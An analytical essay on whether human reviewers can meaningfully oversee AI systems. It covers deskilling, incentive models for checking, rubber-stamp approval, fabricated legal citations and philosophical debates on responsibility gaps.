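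In medicine, the worry is that a lack of skill will go unnoticed. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection at US veterans' clinics rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent after they introduced AI, while it fell slightly at clinics without it. An editorial on that study warned that the device could hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone took it away. Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site, summarises a related argument by Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon. Trainees used to work hard to list the possible diagnoses and learned from the ones they missed, but now they can get a nearly perfect list from a chatbot. Bajaj and Sakran argue that doctors who never learned to reason may not be able to gain the ability later, though those who have forgotten how may recover it.

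### Having a skill and not using it

People can also keep a skill but stop making the effort to use it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave people 12 fraction problems, let only some of them use AI, and then took the AI away. Those who had used it solved fewer of the remaining problems than the others and skipped more. Twelve problems are too few to make anyone forget how to do fractions, so they had more likely become less willing to try. Some participants may have been unable to do fractions from the start and used the AI to pass the entry test, but the researchers ran a second experiment to address this.

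Budzyń and colleagues interpret their own result similarly, suggesting that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. This would explain how such experienced doctors could get worse so quickly, and why the Norwegians showed no loss once they no longer had the AI.

People who lose the ability to check AI may not notice. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants who had worked with AI did not reliably outperform the others once they had to work without it, but they rated their own success higher. A reviewer with the same misplaced confidence would see no reason to ask for help.

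### Which skills can people afford to lose?

Losing a skill is not always bad. Few people regret that calculators have made them worse at long division. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications.

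This reply works when people can recognise a failure without the old skill, or have another way to fix it. A surgeon can see bleeding on a screen without knowing how to open the abdomen. An accountant who is bad at long division can still notice that a total is ten times too large.

Human checking fails when people have given up the skill they need to notice the machine's errors. In some cases, checking the work takes much the same skill as doing it. If an AI system overlooks a polyp, nothing on the screen shows the error, so the doctor will find the polyp only if she can recognise one herself. The same is true of a faint clot on the scan of a patient with chest pain.

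Shen and Tamkin built this distinction into their quiz. They left out questions on writing code, partly because programmers can easily look up the correct syntax. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need to supervise an AI that writes code. The reply therefore doesn't justify abandoning the skills on which their participants did worse.

A hospital may not need every doctor to have these skills. It could have a few specialists audit a sample of the drafts, or use a second AI system to check the first, and this may well catch more errors than tired doctors do. But the specialists would still have to learn on cases that the AI has not already solved for them. The doctor who signs the draft would also be less able to explain it, even if the hospital as a whole had become safer.

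### Flying by hand

Aviation is the usual model for maintaining a skill after most of the work has been automated. Ifeng notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration advises pilots to switch off the autopilot regularly and fly by hand. Bainbridge similarly proposed that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators where that was impractical.

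Simulators let people rehearse rare emergencies safely, and employers can use them to test people repeatedly. But a simulator has to be realistic, and therefore expensive, to teach fast reactions. It also cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies rather than set responses. Passing a simulator test shows that a pilot can handle the failures its designers thought of, but it is weaker evidence that she can handle unexpected failures, which are what airlines most need pilots for.

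Bajaj and Sakran want trainee doctors to handle some cases entirely without AI. The Polish clinics did something similar with experienced doctors when they switched the system off on certain days. If AI did cause the drop in detection on those days, regular practice without it is not enough to keep people alert.

When the AI is useful, practising without it on real patients also puts them at risk. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5 per cent of examinations with AI and 31.9 per cent before they had it, so some patients would have a polyp missed while their doctor practised. For scans, a hospital could avoid this by having doctors diagnose old cases without AI. Since it already knows the outcomes, the hospital could tell from the doctors' scores whether they could still catch the system's mistakes.

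## Why do organisations keep reviewers who do not really review?

A doctor who can catch an AI system's mistakes may still not look for them on an ordinary afternoon with forty drafts to sign. She may have sensible reasons not to check, and her employer may have its own for accepting that.

### When does checking pay?

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the reviewer's side. Suppose she considers only her own costs. Checking a draft costs her *c* in time and effort. The system makes an error in a share *e* of its drafts, a check catches an error with probability *d*, and she pays a penalty *P* for each error she misses. She will check only if

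*e* × *d* × *P* > *c*

Suppose a check costs a reviewer $10 and catches 60 per cent of errors, and she is penalised $500 for each error she misses. If the system gets 5 per cent of drafts wrong, a check saves her $15 in penalties on average, so she checks. If the system improves and gets only 1 per cent wrong, a check saves her $3, which is less than it costs, so she signs without reading even though she is no lazier than before.

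A missed error harms the patient as well as bringing the doctor a penalty. If the harm to the patient comes to $5,000, a check at a 1 per cent error rate prevents $30 of harm for $10 of effort, so it is still worth making for society. At 0.1 per cent it prevents only $3 of harm, and the doctor should spend her time on something else. With these numbers, checking benefits society whenever the error rate is above about 0.33 per cent, but she checks only when it is above 3.3 per cent.

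A more accurate system can let more errors through if the doctor stops checking its work. When 5 per cent of drafts contain errors, she catches more than half of them, and 2 per cent of drafts reach patients uncorrected. When the error rate falls to 3 per cent, she stops checking, so all 3 per cent reach patients. Fewer errors reach patients than before only once the system's error rate falls below 2 per cent.

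An obvious remedy is to raise the penalty. But the penalty needed to keep her checking is *c* / (*e* × *d*), which grows as errors become rarer:

| System's error rate | Penalty needed to make checking pay | Harm prevented by a $10 check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $333 | $150 |
| 1% | $1,667 | $30 |
| 0.5% | $3,333 | $15 |
| 0.1% | $16,667 | $3 |

A penalty of $5,000, equal to the harm, would make her check exactly when checking is worthwhile for society. But if she can pay no more than $2,000, no fine will keep her checking once the error rate drops below about 0.83 per cent. The problem is worst where errors do the most harm. If an error causes $1 million of harm, checks are worth making until the system errs only once in 60,000 drafts, but few employees could pay a penalty large enough to keep them checking until then. Lawmakers could instead put the liability on a firm that can pay.

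The penalty in the model is also an average over all the errors she misses, including those nobody traces to her. If only one in ten leads to a $500 penalty, *P* is $50. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a March 2026 paper on service workers who did not validate AI-generated content, mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors.

Real reviewers are less selfish than the model assumes. Most doctors would check for the patient's sake even if no one could punish them, and in the model conscience has the same effect as a larger *P*. Other omissions make the model too optimistic. A doctor who loses skill catches fewer errors, and one who has seen two hundred good drafts may underestimate the error rate. The hospital also partly controls how burdensome checking is. If it expects forty signatures an hour, a doctor who stops to open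 a scan falls behind and has to explain why.

### Who should have the final say?

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies the related choice of whether an organisation should give the final say to a worker or an AI system. The AI discovers the best option with a fixed probability, while the worker's chance of discovering it depends on how hard she tries. Whichever lacks the final say can still pass on any findings.

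If the AI has the final say, the worker's effort matters only when the AI produces nothing. In the simplest version of the model, where the AI succeeds with probability *E*, the worker's effort is 1 − *E*. She tries half as hard as she would alone when the AI succeeds half the time, and a tenth as hard when it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

She tries harder if she has the final say, because finding an answer then lets her get her own way. Her effort becomes 1 − *βE*, where *β* runs from just above 0 to 1 and measures how well the AI's choice would suit her. With *β* at 0.5 and an AI that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, her effort is 0.55, compared with 0.1 if she lacks the final say. Her effort still falls as the AI improves, but more slowly.

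A firm may therefore do better to let the worker decide, even if the AI's choices would serve the firm's interests more closely. It may also gain from using a less reliable AI than it could have. Suppose a worker wants exactly what the firm wants and would always find the best option if she worked alone. If the firm adds an AI that has the final say and finds the best option half the time, she halves her effort, and together they find it only 75 per cent of the time. Once the AI is good enough, the firm should let it decide.

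In this model, a worker with the final say can really choose and cares which option wins. Neither may be true of the doctor. Her signature gives her formal authority, but if a manager questions every change she makes and she gains nothing from being right, the model gives no reason to expect that authority alone to make her put in much effort.

### Do people make less effort with better AI?

The best-known test of this idea is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, run with advice from a recruitment company. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. The others got recommendations from an AI that was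 right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time, and they knew how accurate it was. All the recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

The first 12 applications were for practice. The table gives approximate results for the other 32, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

| AI assistance | Followed the AI | Seconds per application | Right decisions |
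|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Always right | 85% | 19 | 85% |

As the theory predicts, recruiters with the better of the two imperfect systems followed it more often and spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the worse one. But recruiters with the better system spent about as long as those who had no AI, so the time difference seems to have arisen because the worse system made recruiters unusually careful.

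Dell'Acqua concludes that organisations may sometimes get better results from worse AI, but the evidence for that is weaker. The difference between 75 and 74 per cent could easily be chance. A second measure, which also counted how confident the recruiters were, favoured the worse AI more clearly, but the result was only borderline statistically significant. Recruiters with the good AI did slightly better than those with no AI, though not significantly so, but Ethan Mollick says they did worse in a popular retelling quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024).

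Both groups would have done at least about as well by accepting every recommendation. The recruiters with the stronger AI lost roughly 11 points of accuracy by overruling it. Those with the weaker AI worked 50% longer than people with no AI and were about as accurate as the AI alone. The experiment supports the claim that people adjust their effort to the quality of the AI, but it does not show that the extra effort helped much. It also provides little evidence about very reliable systems, since even the better imperfect AI was wrong about one time in seven.

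### When making things gets cheaper than checking them

The models discussed so far vary the AI's accuracy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) looks at costs instead. Suppose a report costs $100 to write and $10 to check. Checking is then about 9 per cent of the total cost. If an AI system can write the report for $1, checking becomes about 91 per cent of the total, and it is the only large cost left for a manager who wants to save money to cut.

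Catalini and colleagues give each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

- **Cost to automate:** the task's complexity, divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge.
- **Cost to verify:** an expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for the result to become clear and divided by the expert's experience.

Computing power grows quickly, so the cost of doing work with AI falls quickly, but people still need years to build the experience to check that work. Some results are also slow to appear. A programmer learns of certain errors within milliseconds, while a bad investment may look fine for years. More experienced people can judge such work sooner, but if their wages rise faster than their speed, checking gets more expensive.

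A firm automates a task when a machine can do it for less than a worker's wage. It can afford to have people verify the result only if that costs less than the task's budget for checking. Catalini and colleagues place tasks that meet the first condition but not the second in a "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm can make money by using unchecked work from these tasks, because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk.

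Catalini and colleagues think human review is unstable even where firms can afford it today. When firms automate entry-level work, juniors lose the practice they need to become reviewers. The remaining experts correct the AI's output, and their corrections become training data that helps AI take over more of their work. Firms could use a second AI as the reviewer, but it may share the first one's blind spots and approve the same mistakes.

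This theory's main prediction depends on how fast two costs will fall. Catalini and colleagues call their predictions testable, but they assume the shape of the cost curves rather than measuring them. They cite a study that found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline fits their account of juniors losing practice, but it does not show that firms will later run short of competent reviewers.

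The cost of checking may also fall faster than expected. *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a summary from MIT Sloan, describes the time a person needs to check AI work as fixed by biology. In the paper's own formula, though, the cost drops if results become clear sooner or if people gain experience faster. A hospital could easily check its AI's diagnoses, for example, if a cheap blood test could confirm each one. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in both improvements, through tools that make an AI system's behaviour easier to inspect and through simulated practice.

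### Approval in bulk

People can delegate their judgement to software much simpler than advanced AI. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on software that the US health insurer Cigna used to process claims. It checked each claim against a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and sent mismatches to a company doctor to reject. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former company doctor described signing off the rejections in batches of fifty without opening the patients' files.

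Under insurance rules in many US states, a doctor is expected to exercise medical judgement before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed the rejections, but nobody can exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds. The doctors also had little to fear from a mistake, since a company document estimated that only about 5 per cent of patients would appeal. Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that the process sped up payment for routine, low-cost claims, did not use AI, and took place after treatment, so no one was refused care. The timing matters to patients' health but does not change who decided the claims, and some patients still got a bill.

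Many coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, ask the user for permission before they change a file or run a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of these requests, and warned that people who see many of them stop paying close attention. The approval rate alone does not prove this, because careful users would also approve 93 per cent of requests if that share were harmless.

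Another Anthropic study from 2026 found that experienced users were about twice as likely as new ones to let the agent run without asking for approval, but also interrupted it more often. Some may have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, and focused their attention where they thought it would help more. It is harder to tell whether they interrupted at the right moments.

The most detailed evidence on review at scale comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of its developers and about 196,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The company doubled its output in ten months. AI caused between half and all of the increase, depending on how much of a company-wide rise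 in early 2026 was due to AI.

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle. The company responded mainly by using AI to review the code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

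The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a roughly fixed amount of careful attention, and to have approved the extra work without it.

But this did no obvious harm to the company. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Perhaps the lost reviews had never caught many problems, or the automated ones caught as many. He and colleagues warn that these measures are coarse and could miss security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in a few years. Reviewers also did not approve AI-written code without scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written with AI received slightly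 more human comments and took longer to review.

A reviewer may approve a code change without comment because they read it carefully and found nothing to say, or because they approved it automatically. A manager could not tell which from the company's records, so a nominal reviewer is hard to detect even for an employer who wants to find one.

### What a signature is worth to a firm

Many employers have reasons not to check closely whether their reviewers really review. A reviewer's signature is an easy way to show compliance wherever a law, a contract or an insurer requires a person to decide. It reassures customers, who may not want a machine to decide alone. It also identifies an employee to blame if something goes wrong.

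That last benefit can itself make careful review unprofitable. Suppose a hospital's AI produces 1,000 drafts a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and a check costs $10 and catches 60 per cent of errors, as before. Checking every draft costs $10,000 and catches six errors. If each missed error would cost the hospital $3,000, careful review saves it $18,000, which is more than the checks cost. Now suppose the doctor's signature lets the hospital shift half the cost of each missed error to her or her insurer, whether or not she read the draft. Careful review then saves the hospital only $9,000, which is less than the checks cost, so the hospital is better off financially if doctors sign drafts without reading them.

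Employers often have to pay for their employees' carelessness, which limits how much liability they can shift in this way. A hospital may also keep a light review for good reasons, such as having a doctor available for the rare draft that looks absurd. Incentives explain why a firm might tolerate review that exists only on paper, but they do not prove that any particular firm planned it. A manager may raise the hourly target without ever thinking about what the reviewer's signature is for.

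*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a recent US case in which the court penalised a lawyer but not his firm. The lawyer, who chaired the firm's subcommittee on AI, filed a brief with quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited. When someone pointed this out, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the courts had decided. The firm had written rules on AI and had trained over 200 members of staff. The court made the lawyer pay $2,500 out of his own pocket.

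There is a good argument for the court's decision, since a firm that trains its staff deserves some credit and this lawyer had every chance to open the cases. But if courts give that credit without asking whether anyone had time to follow the policy, a firm can protect itself with a document and a training course, which cost much less than the hours needed to check each filing.

### Does being answerable make people check?

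The penalty in the model relies on people responding to consequences. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a mild consequence in 2000, with students who monitored a simulated flight using an automated aid that sometimes failed. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than the others. Accountability for something else, such as speed, did not have the same benefit.

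The students faced an awkward conversation rather than a fine, so the result suggests that having to explain a decision can help even without liability. It also suggests that the benefit depends on what people have to explain, so a hospital that asks its doctors to account only for their backlog should not expect them to catch more errors.

But in an earlier experiment by the same group, telling professional pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt strongly responsible for how they worked with the automation did check more and make fewer errors. Professionals may have habits that a brief instruction from a researcher cannot change. These experiments are more than twenty years old, and they involved automated aids much simpler than a language model that can generate arguments for its answer.

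### Fabricated citations

Language models sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers have cited these cases to judges. This mistake should be easy to prevent. A lawyer can look up a citation in a couple of minutes, and the search will almost always reveal a fake. The opposing side has good reason to check too, and the lawyer who signs a filing is personally responsible for it.

The High Court in London dealt with two such cases together in June 2025. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, and 18 of the 45 cases cited were not real. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face proceedings for contempt of court. It also said that guidance alone was not enough to stop the problem.

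Lawyers kept submitting false citations after the warning. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who keeps a public database of decisions about them, lists a British immigration case from November 2025 in which a lawyer had cited one invented case and misrepresented four real ones. The tribunal's decision led to another referral. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, found that the problem also persisted in the United States, where courts have issued orders on the use of AI and lawyers can take courses on it.

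The database had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October and counted 587 US entries that involved a lawyer: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from about the first nine months of 2026. Law360 Canada separately counted 7 Canadian decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026.

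The rise is surprising if lawyers weigh costs as the model assumes. Suppose looking up a citation takes $10 worth of a lawyer's time and always exposes a fake, and the penalty for missing one is $3,000. Checking then saves money on average if more than one citation in 300 is false. That penalty is the median among US lawyers in Vaquill's data who had to pay something, and it excludes the damage to their reputation. Some paid much more, including a New York lawyer who had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

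But the penalty is far from certain. Only 158 of the 587 entries record a payment of more than a dollar. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in which a US appeals court merely reminded a lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of false citations and wanted sanctions. If only one fake citation in ten led to a $3,000 penalty, checking would save money only if more than one citation in 30 were fake.

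Many of these lawyers probably made no such calculation. Pfefferkorn describes them as submitting the fake cases unwittingly. A lawyer who believes that the tool does not invent cases has no reason to check for them, however large the penalty. News of sanctions can still teach other lawyers that the risk exists, but then the sanctions work more as a warning about the tool than as a threat.

### What the count cannot show

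The growing number of known cases with fake citations does not show that sanctions have failed. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 documents written with AI in one year and 100,000 in the next, and the number with fake citations rises from 100 to 500. The count is five times higher, but the rate has halved from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Nobody knows how many filings actually use AI, so nobody can say whether lawyers have become more or less careful with it. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the known cases are few compared with all US litigation, and that courts may have missed others.

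People representing themselves account for 885 of the database's 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's analysis, and no professional body can discipline them. Their numbers may be growing for other reasons too. A working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, reported in the legal newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, found that since generative AI appeared, more people have brought cases to US federal courts without a lawyer, and that they file more documents in each case.

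The number of cases has also started to fall. Robert gives worldwide figures of 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure will grow because the quarter was not over and old decisions take time to reach the database. The total rose by 150 between October 10 and November 23, more than the fourth-quarter count, so some of the additions must have been earlier decisions. Still, the decline from the first quarter to the third looks real.

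Charlotin mostly credits better AI, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. If he is right, AI tools now make errors less often, and lawyers may be checking no more than before. Fear of sanctions could also have contributed, but the two effects cannot be separated using the database. That would be possible only if similar lawyers using the same tools had faced different penalties.

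The remaining errors may also be harder to find. In the British immigration case, four of the five bad citations were to real decisions that the lawyer had misrepresented, and all the cases in the brief that Brinsa describes were real. A quick search exposes an invented case, but to catch a misrepresented one, a lawyer has to read and understand the decision, which takes more work and succeeds less often. A lawyer who has learned to confirm only that each case exists would miss these errors and might believe that she had checked the citations.

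### When disagreeing with the machine is risky

Liability can also push reviewers towards agreement. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some learned that an AI system had also missed it, and others that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. In the brain-bleed case, about 73 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too. In the cancer case, the figures were about 79 and 64 per cent.

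Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer found something similar in 2021 when they asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who harmed a patient with the wrong dose of a drug. People judged the doctor less harshly for accepting an AI's advice to give standard treatment than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual treatment, rejecting its advice did not soften their judgment to a comparable degree.

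The jurors' reaction is understandable, because a radiologist who ignores a correct warning has had one more chance to avoid the mistake than a colleague who never got a warning. But jurors mostly see the disagreements that ended badly. When a radiologist rightly dismisses a false alarm, the patient goes home healthy and no jury hears of it. Radiologists will hear about the verdicts in the cases that do reach a jury.

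The studies used short written cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation. They measured what jurors would do, not whether radiologists change their behaviour in response. If radiologists do, patients could benefit when the AI is usually right, and the main drawback would be extra scans after its false alarms. But a hospital that relies on its radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes needs them to disagree with it, and a radiologist who misses a bleed has less to fear from a jury if the AI missed it too.

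## Can a harm be left with no one responsible for it?

After the patient with the missed blood clot collapses, the doctor may say she had only a minute for each draft, the hospital may say a doctor approved the diagnosis, and the developer may say no diagnostic system is perfect. All three could be telling the truth. Philosophers disagree about whether such a case leaves a responsibility gap, in which no one meets the conditions for responsibility. The problem also arises in court, because under fault-based liability the patient must prove that a particular person or organisation was at fault.

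### Matthias's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with ordinary objects. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Everyone knows how a candle should behave, and that knowledge gives the user control over it. Matthias argues that this reasoning fails for machines that learn:

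1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
3. Neither of them therefore has enough control over that behaviour.
4. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for it.

The programmer of conventional software writes every instruction, so she can find a faulty one and fix it. The trainer of a neural network can't correct errors this way, because the network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that no one can interpret directly. If the system also keeps learning while people use it, it has to make some mistakes to improve.

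In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but cannot predict what the lifts will do on a given afternoon. Matthias adds that a statistic, such as 97 per cent of lifts working almost perfectly, does not determine who is responsible for a failure. Many of his critics disagree, because they think that people who use a machine knowing it sometimes fails may know enough to be responsible.

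Matthias also discusses a system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias rejects this solution because the system is meant for places that have no expert. The hospital in our example does have an expert, but if she lacks the time or skill to catch the system's errors, she still doesn't have the control that Matthias thinks responsibility requires.

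Many current AI systems do not learn during use, which makes them easier to test than the machines Matthias had in mind. Testing shows how often a system fails, but it does not show which patient the next failure will affect.

### Many hands and four gaps

Even a computer system that does not learn can create a responsibility gap. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum pointed out that many people contribute to a computer system, so when it causes harm, each person's share can look too small to deserve blame. She also observed that people treat bugs as inevitable and readily blame the computer.

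Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that AI worsens this old problem, and that people who discuss "the" responsibility gap often mean different things. They distinguish four gaps, which the table illustrates with a hospital example.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody could have predicted that the system would miss this clot |
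| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | The doctor cannot tell the patient why the system proposed pneumonia |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to the public | A public hospital depends on a contractor that won't disclose how the system works |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they must prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | The hospital assumes that the developer has tested for rare conditions, and the developer assumes that doctors will catch them |

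Matthias's argument mainly concerns culpability. A society could close the culpability gap and leave the others open, for example by blaming a manager who still couldn't explain the diagnosis. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if people can regularly avoid blame for what they do wrong, they will have less reason to be careful, and victims will be less likely to get compensation. They also warn that the public may look for a scapegoat.

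### Blaming whoever chose the system

One reply to Matthias is that responsibility can lie with the person who decided to use the machine rather than with its operator. Himmelreich (2019) argues this about autonomous weapons. The argument for a responsibility gap depends on the assumption that commanders have no control over whether such a weapon inflicts harm. Himmelreich rejects that assumption and suggests more generally that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

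Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept something similar. In their example, a commander with enough training and knowledge who still chooses to send an unpredictable system on a mission can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. By the same reasoning, a hospital manager can be culpable if she knows that a system misses some clots and still gives doctors only a minute per draft to find them.

This closes the culpability gap when someone with authority knew or should have known of the danger. It only narrows the two accountability gaps, because the manager can explain to patients or the public why the hospital uses the system, but perhaps not why it missed this clot. It also does not guarantee active responsibility, since a manager may not realise that she is responsible for managing the risk.

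Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that a machine's autonomy does not excuse carelessness or malice. He imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to reduce the risks. She can't predict what it will do, but she is plainly to blame if it hurts someone. A responsibility gap could therefore arise only when everyone involved took proper care, and he thinks that people who believe in gaps have yet to specify such a case.

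Königs also argues that a gap of this kind would be fairly harmless. Blame, a duty to pay for the damage, and punishment all discourage carelessness. If the gap never covers careless people, all three still apply to them. So he would close the culpability gap for careless and malicious people and tolerate whatever remains. This would also preserve the motive to take care, which is one part of active responsibility, but it wouldn't help anyone explain a decision.

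Suppose a hospital tests a system thoroughly and finds that it misses one clot in every 1,000 drafts, far fewer than its doctors would. The hospital tells patients about the risk and gives doctors reasonable time to check the drafts. If the system and the doctor both miss a patient's clot and the patient is badly hurt, nobody has been careless. But the same could happen with a blood test that gives a false result once in 1,000 times, so it is not clear that the system's autonomy has created the gap in responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a related argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. Society accepts this if engineers have taken all reasonable precautions.

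Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the hard part is deciding which precautions are reasonable for AI. If engineers decide for themselves, they may honestly conclude that nobody is to blame when an informed outsider would disagree. Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that calling something a gap in responsibility already implies that it matters, so it makes no sense to accept that gaps exist and be indifferent to them. He may be right about the word “gap”, but that doesn't show that a blameless accident is worse when it involves AI.

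A more serious weakness is that Königs sets aside the problem of many hands. The engineer in his example designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone, so there is no doubt about whose carelessness caused the harm. When hospitals, developers and doctors share the work, each can be slightly careless, and it may be unclear whose carelessness caused the harm.

### No gap, or too many people to ask?

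In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard goes further than Königs. Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible. If we can't, it wouldn't be fitting to blame anyone, so the demand for someone to blame is mistaken. Either way, there is no gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly argue that each harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think we should worry instead about whether the machine's level of risk is acceptable.

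This reasoning removes the culpability gap by showing that whenever blame is deserved, someone can receive it. It doesn't remove the other three gaps. For example, a patient who accepts that nobody deserves blame may still want to know why the hospital sent her home.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the usual problem is that too many people are responsible. His model is a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did everything they should have. For an AI system, this could include engineers, testers and users.

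Kiener's account could close much of the moral accountability gap, but it can require little of the people who must answer. The driver may only need to explain that he took care, acknowledge his part and apologise. A doctor could do the same without knowing how the AI works. But the doctor would not have to bear any consequences, and so would not be fully answerable. And if a dozen people owe the patient an answer, they may all apologise without her learning what went wrong.

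Nyholm and Lang accept that opaque medical AI creates responsibility gaps, and propose that the people involved voluntarily take some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. This could help with all four gaps if those people are sincere, but the hospitals that most need to take responsibility may be the least willing to do so.

### When a gap may be welcome

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are worth keeping. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which people must sacrifice one important moral claim to satisfy another. For example, a doctor with time to save only one of two patients will fail someone whatever she does. Such choices are distressing, and the public may unfairly punish her for either decision. A machine could decide without suffering, and letting it do so could spare her both the distress and the punishment, provided people do not then insist on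 blaming someone for its choice.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who handed budget decisions to a machine would remain just as responsible as if they had decided themselves. Danaher replies that delegating can be sensible and blameless even when the resulting choice is painful, and that people should not have been blamed for a tragic choice in the first place.

Danaher gives a reason to leave the culpability gap open for certain decisions, but his argument does not close any of the four gaps. It also supports leaving part of the active responsibility gap open, since people would no longer feel obliged to make those decisions themselves. He still wants them to discuss openly, in advance, whether a choice is really tragic and whether the machine is reliable, because he recognises that dishonest organisations could otherwise use a machine to disguise their own part in a decision.

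The missed clot is not a tragic choice, because making the correct diagnosis would not have required the doctor to sacrifice anyone. Danaher's argument might cover a system that allocates the last intensive care bed, but not the ordinary diagnostic mistakes at issue in the argument about dependence. He also warns that people who rush to fill a responsibility gap may create a moral crumple zone by blaming a user who had little control.

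### What a patient would have to prove

Even if someone always deserves blame, an injured patient may be unable to prove who it is. Most versions of negligence law require her to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage. Dependence on AI affects some of these elements much more than others.

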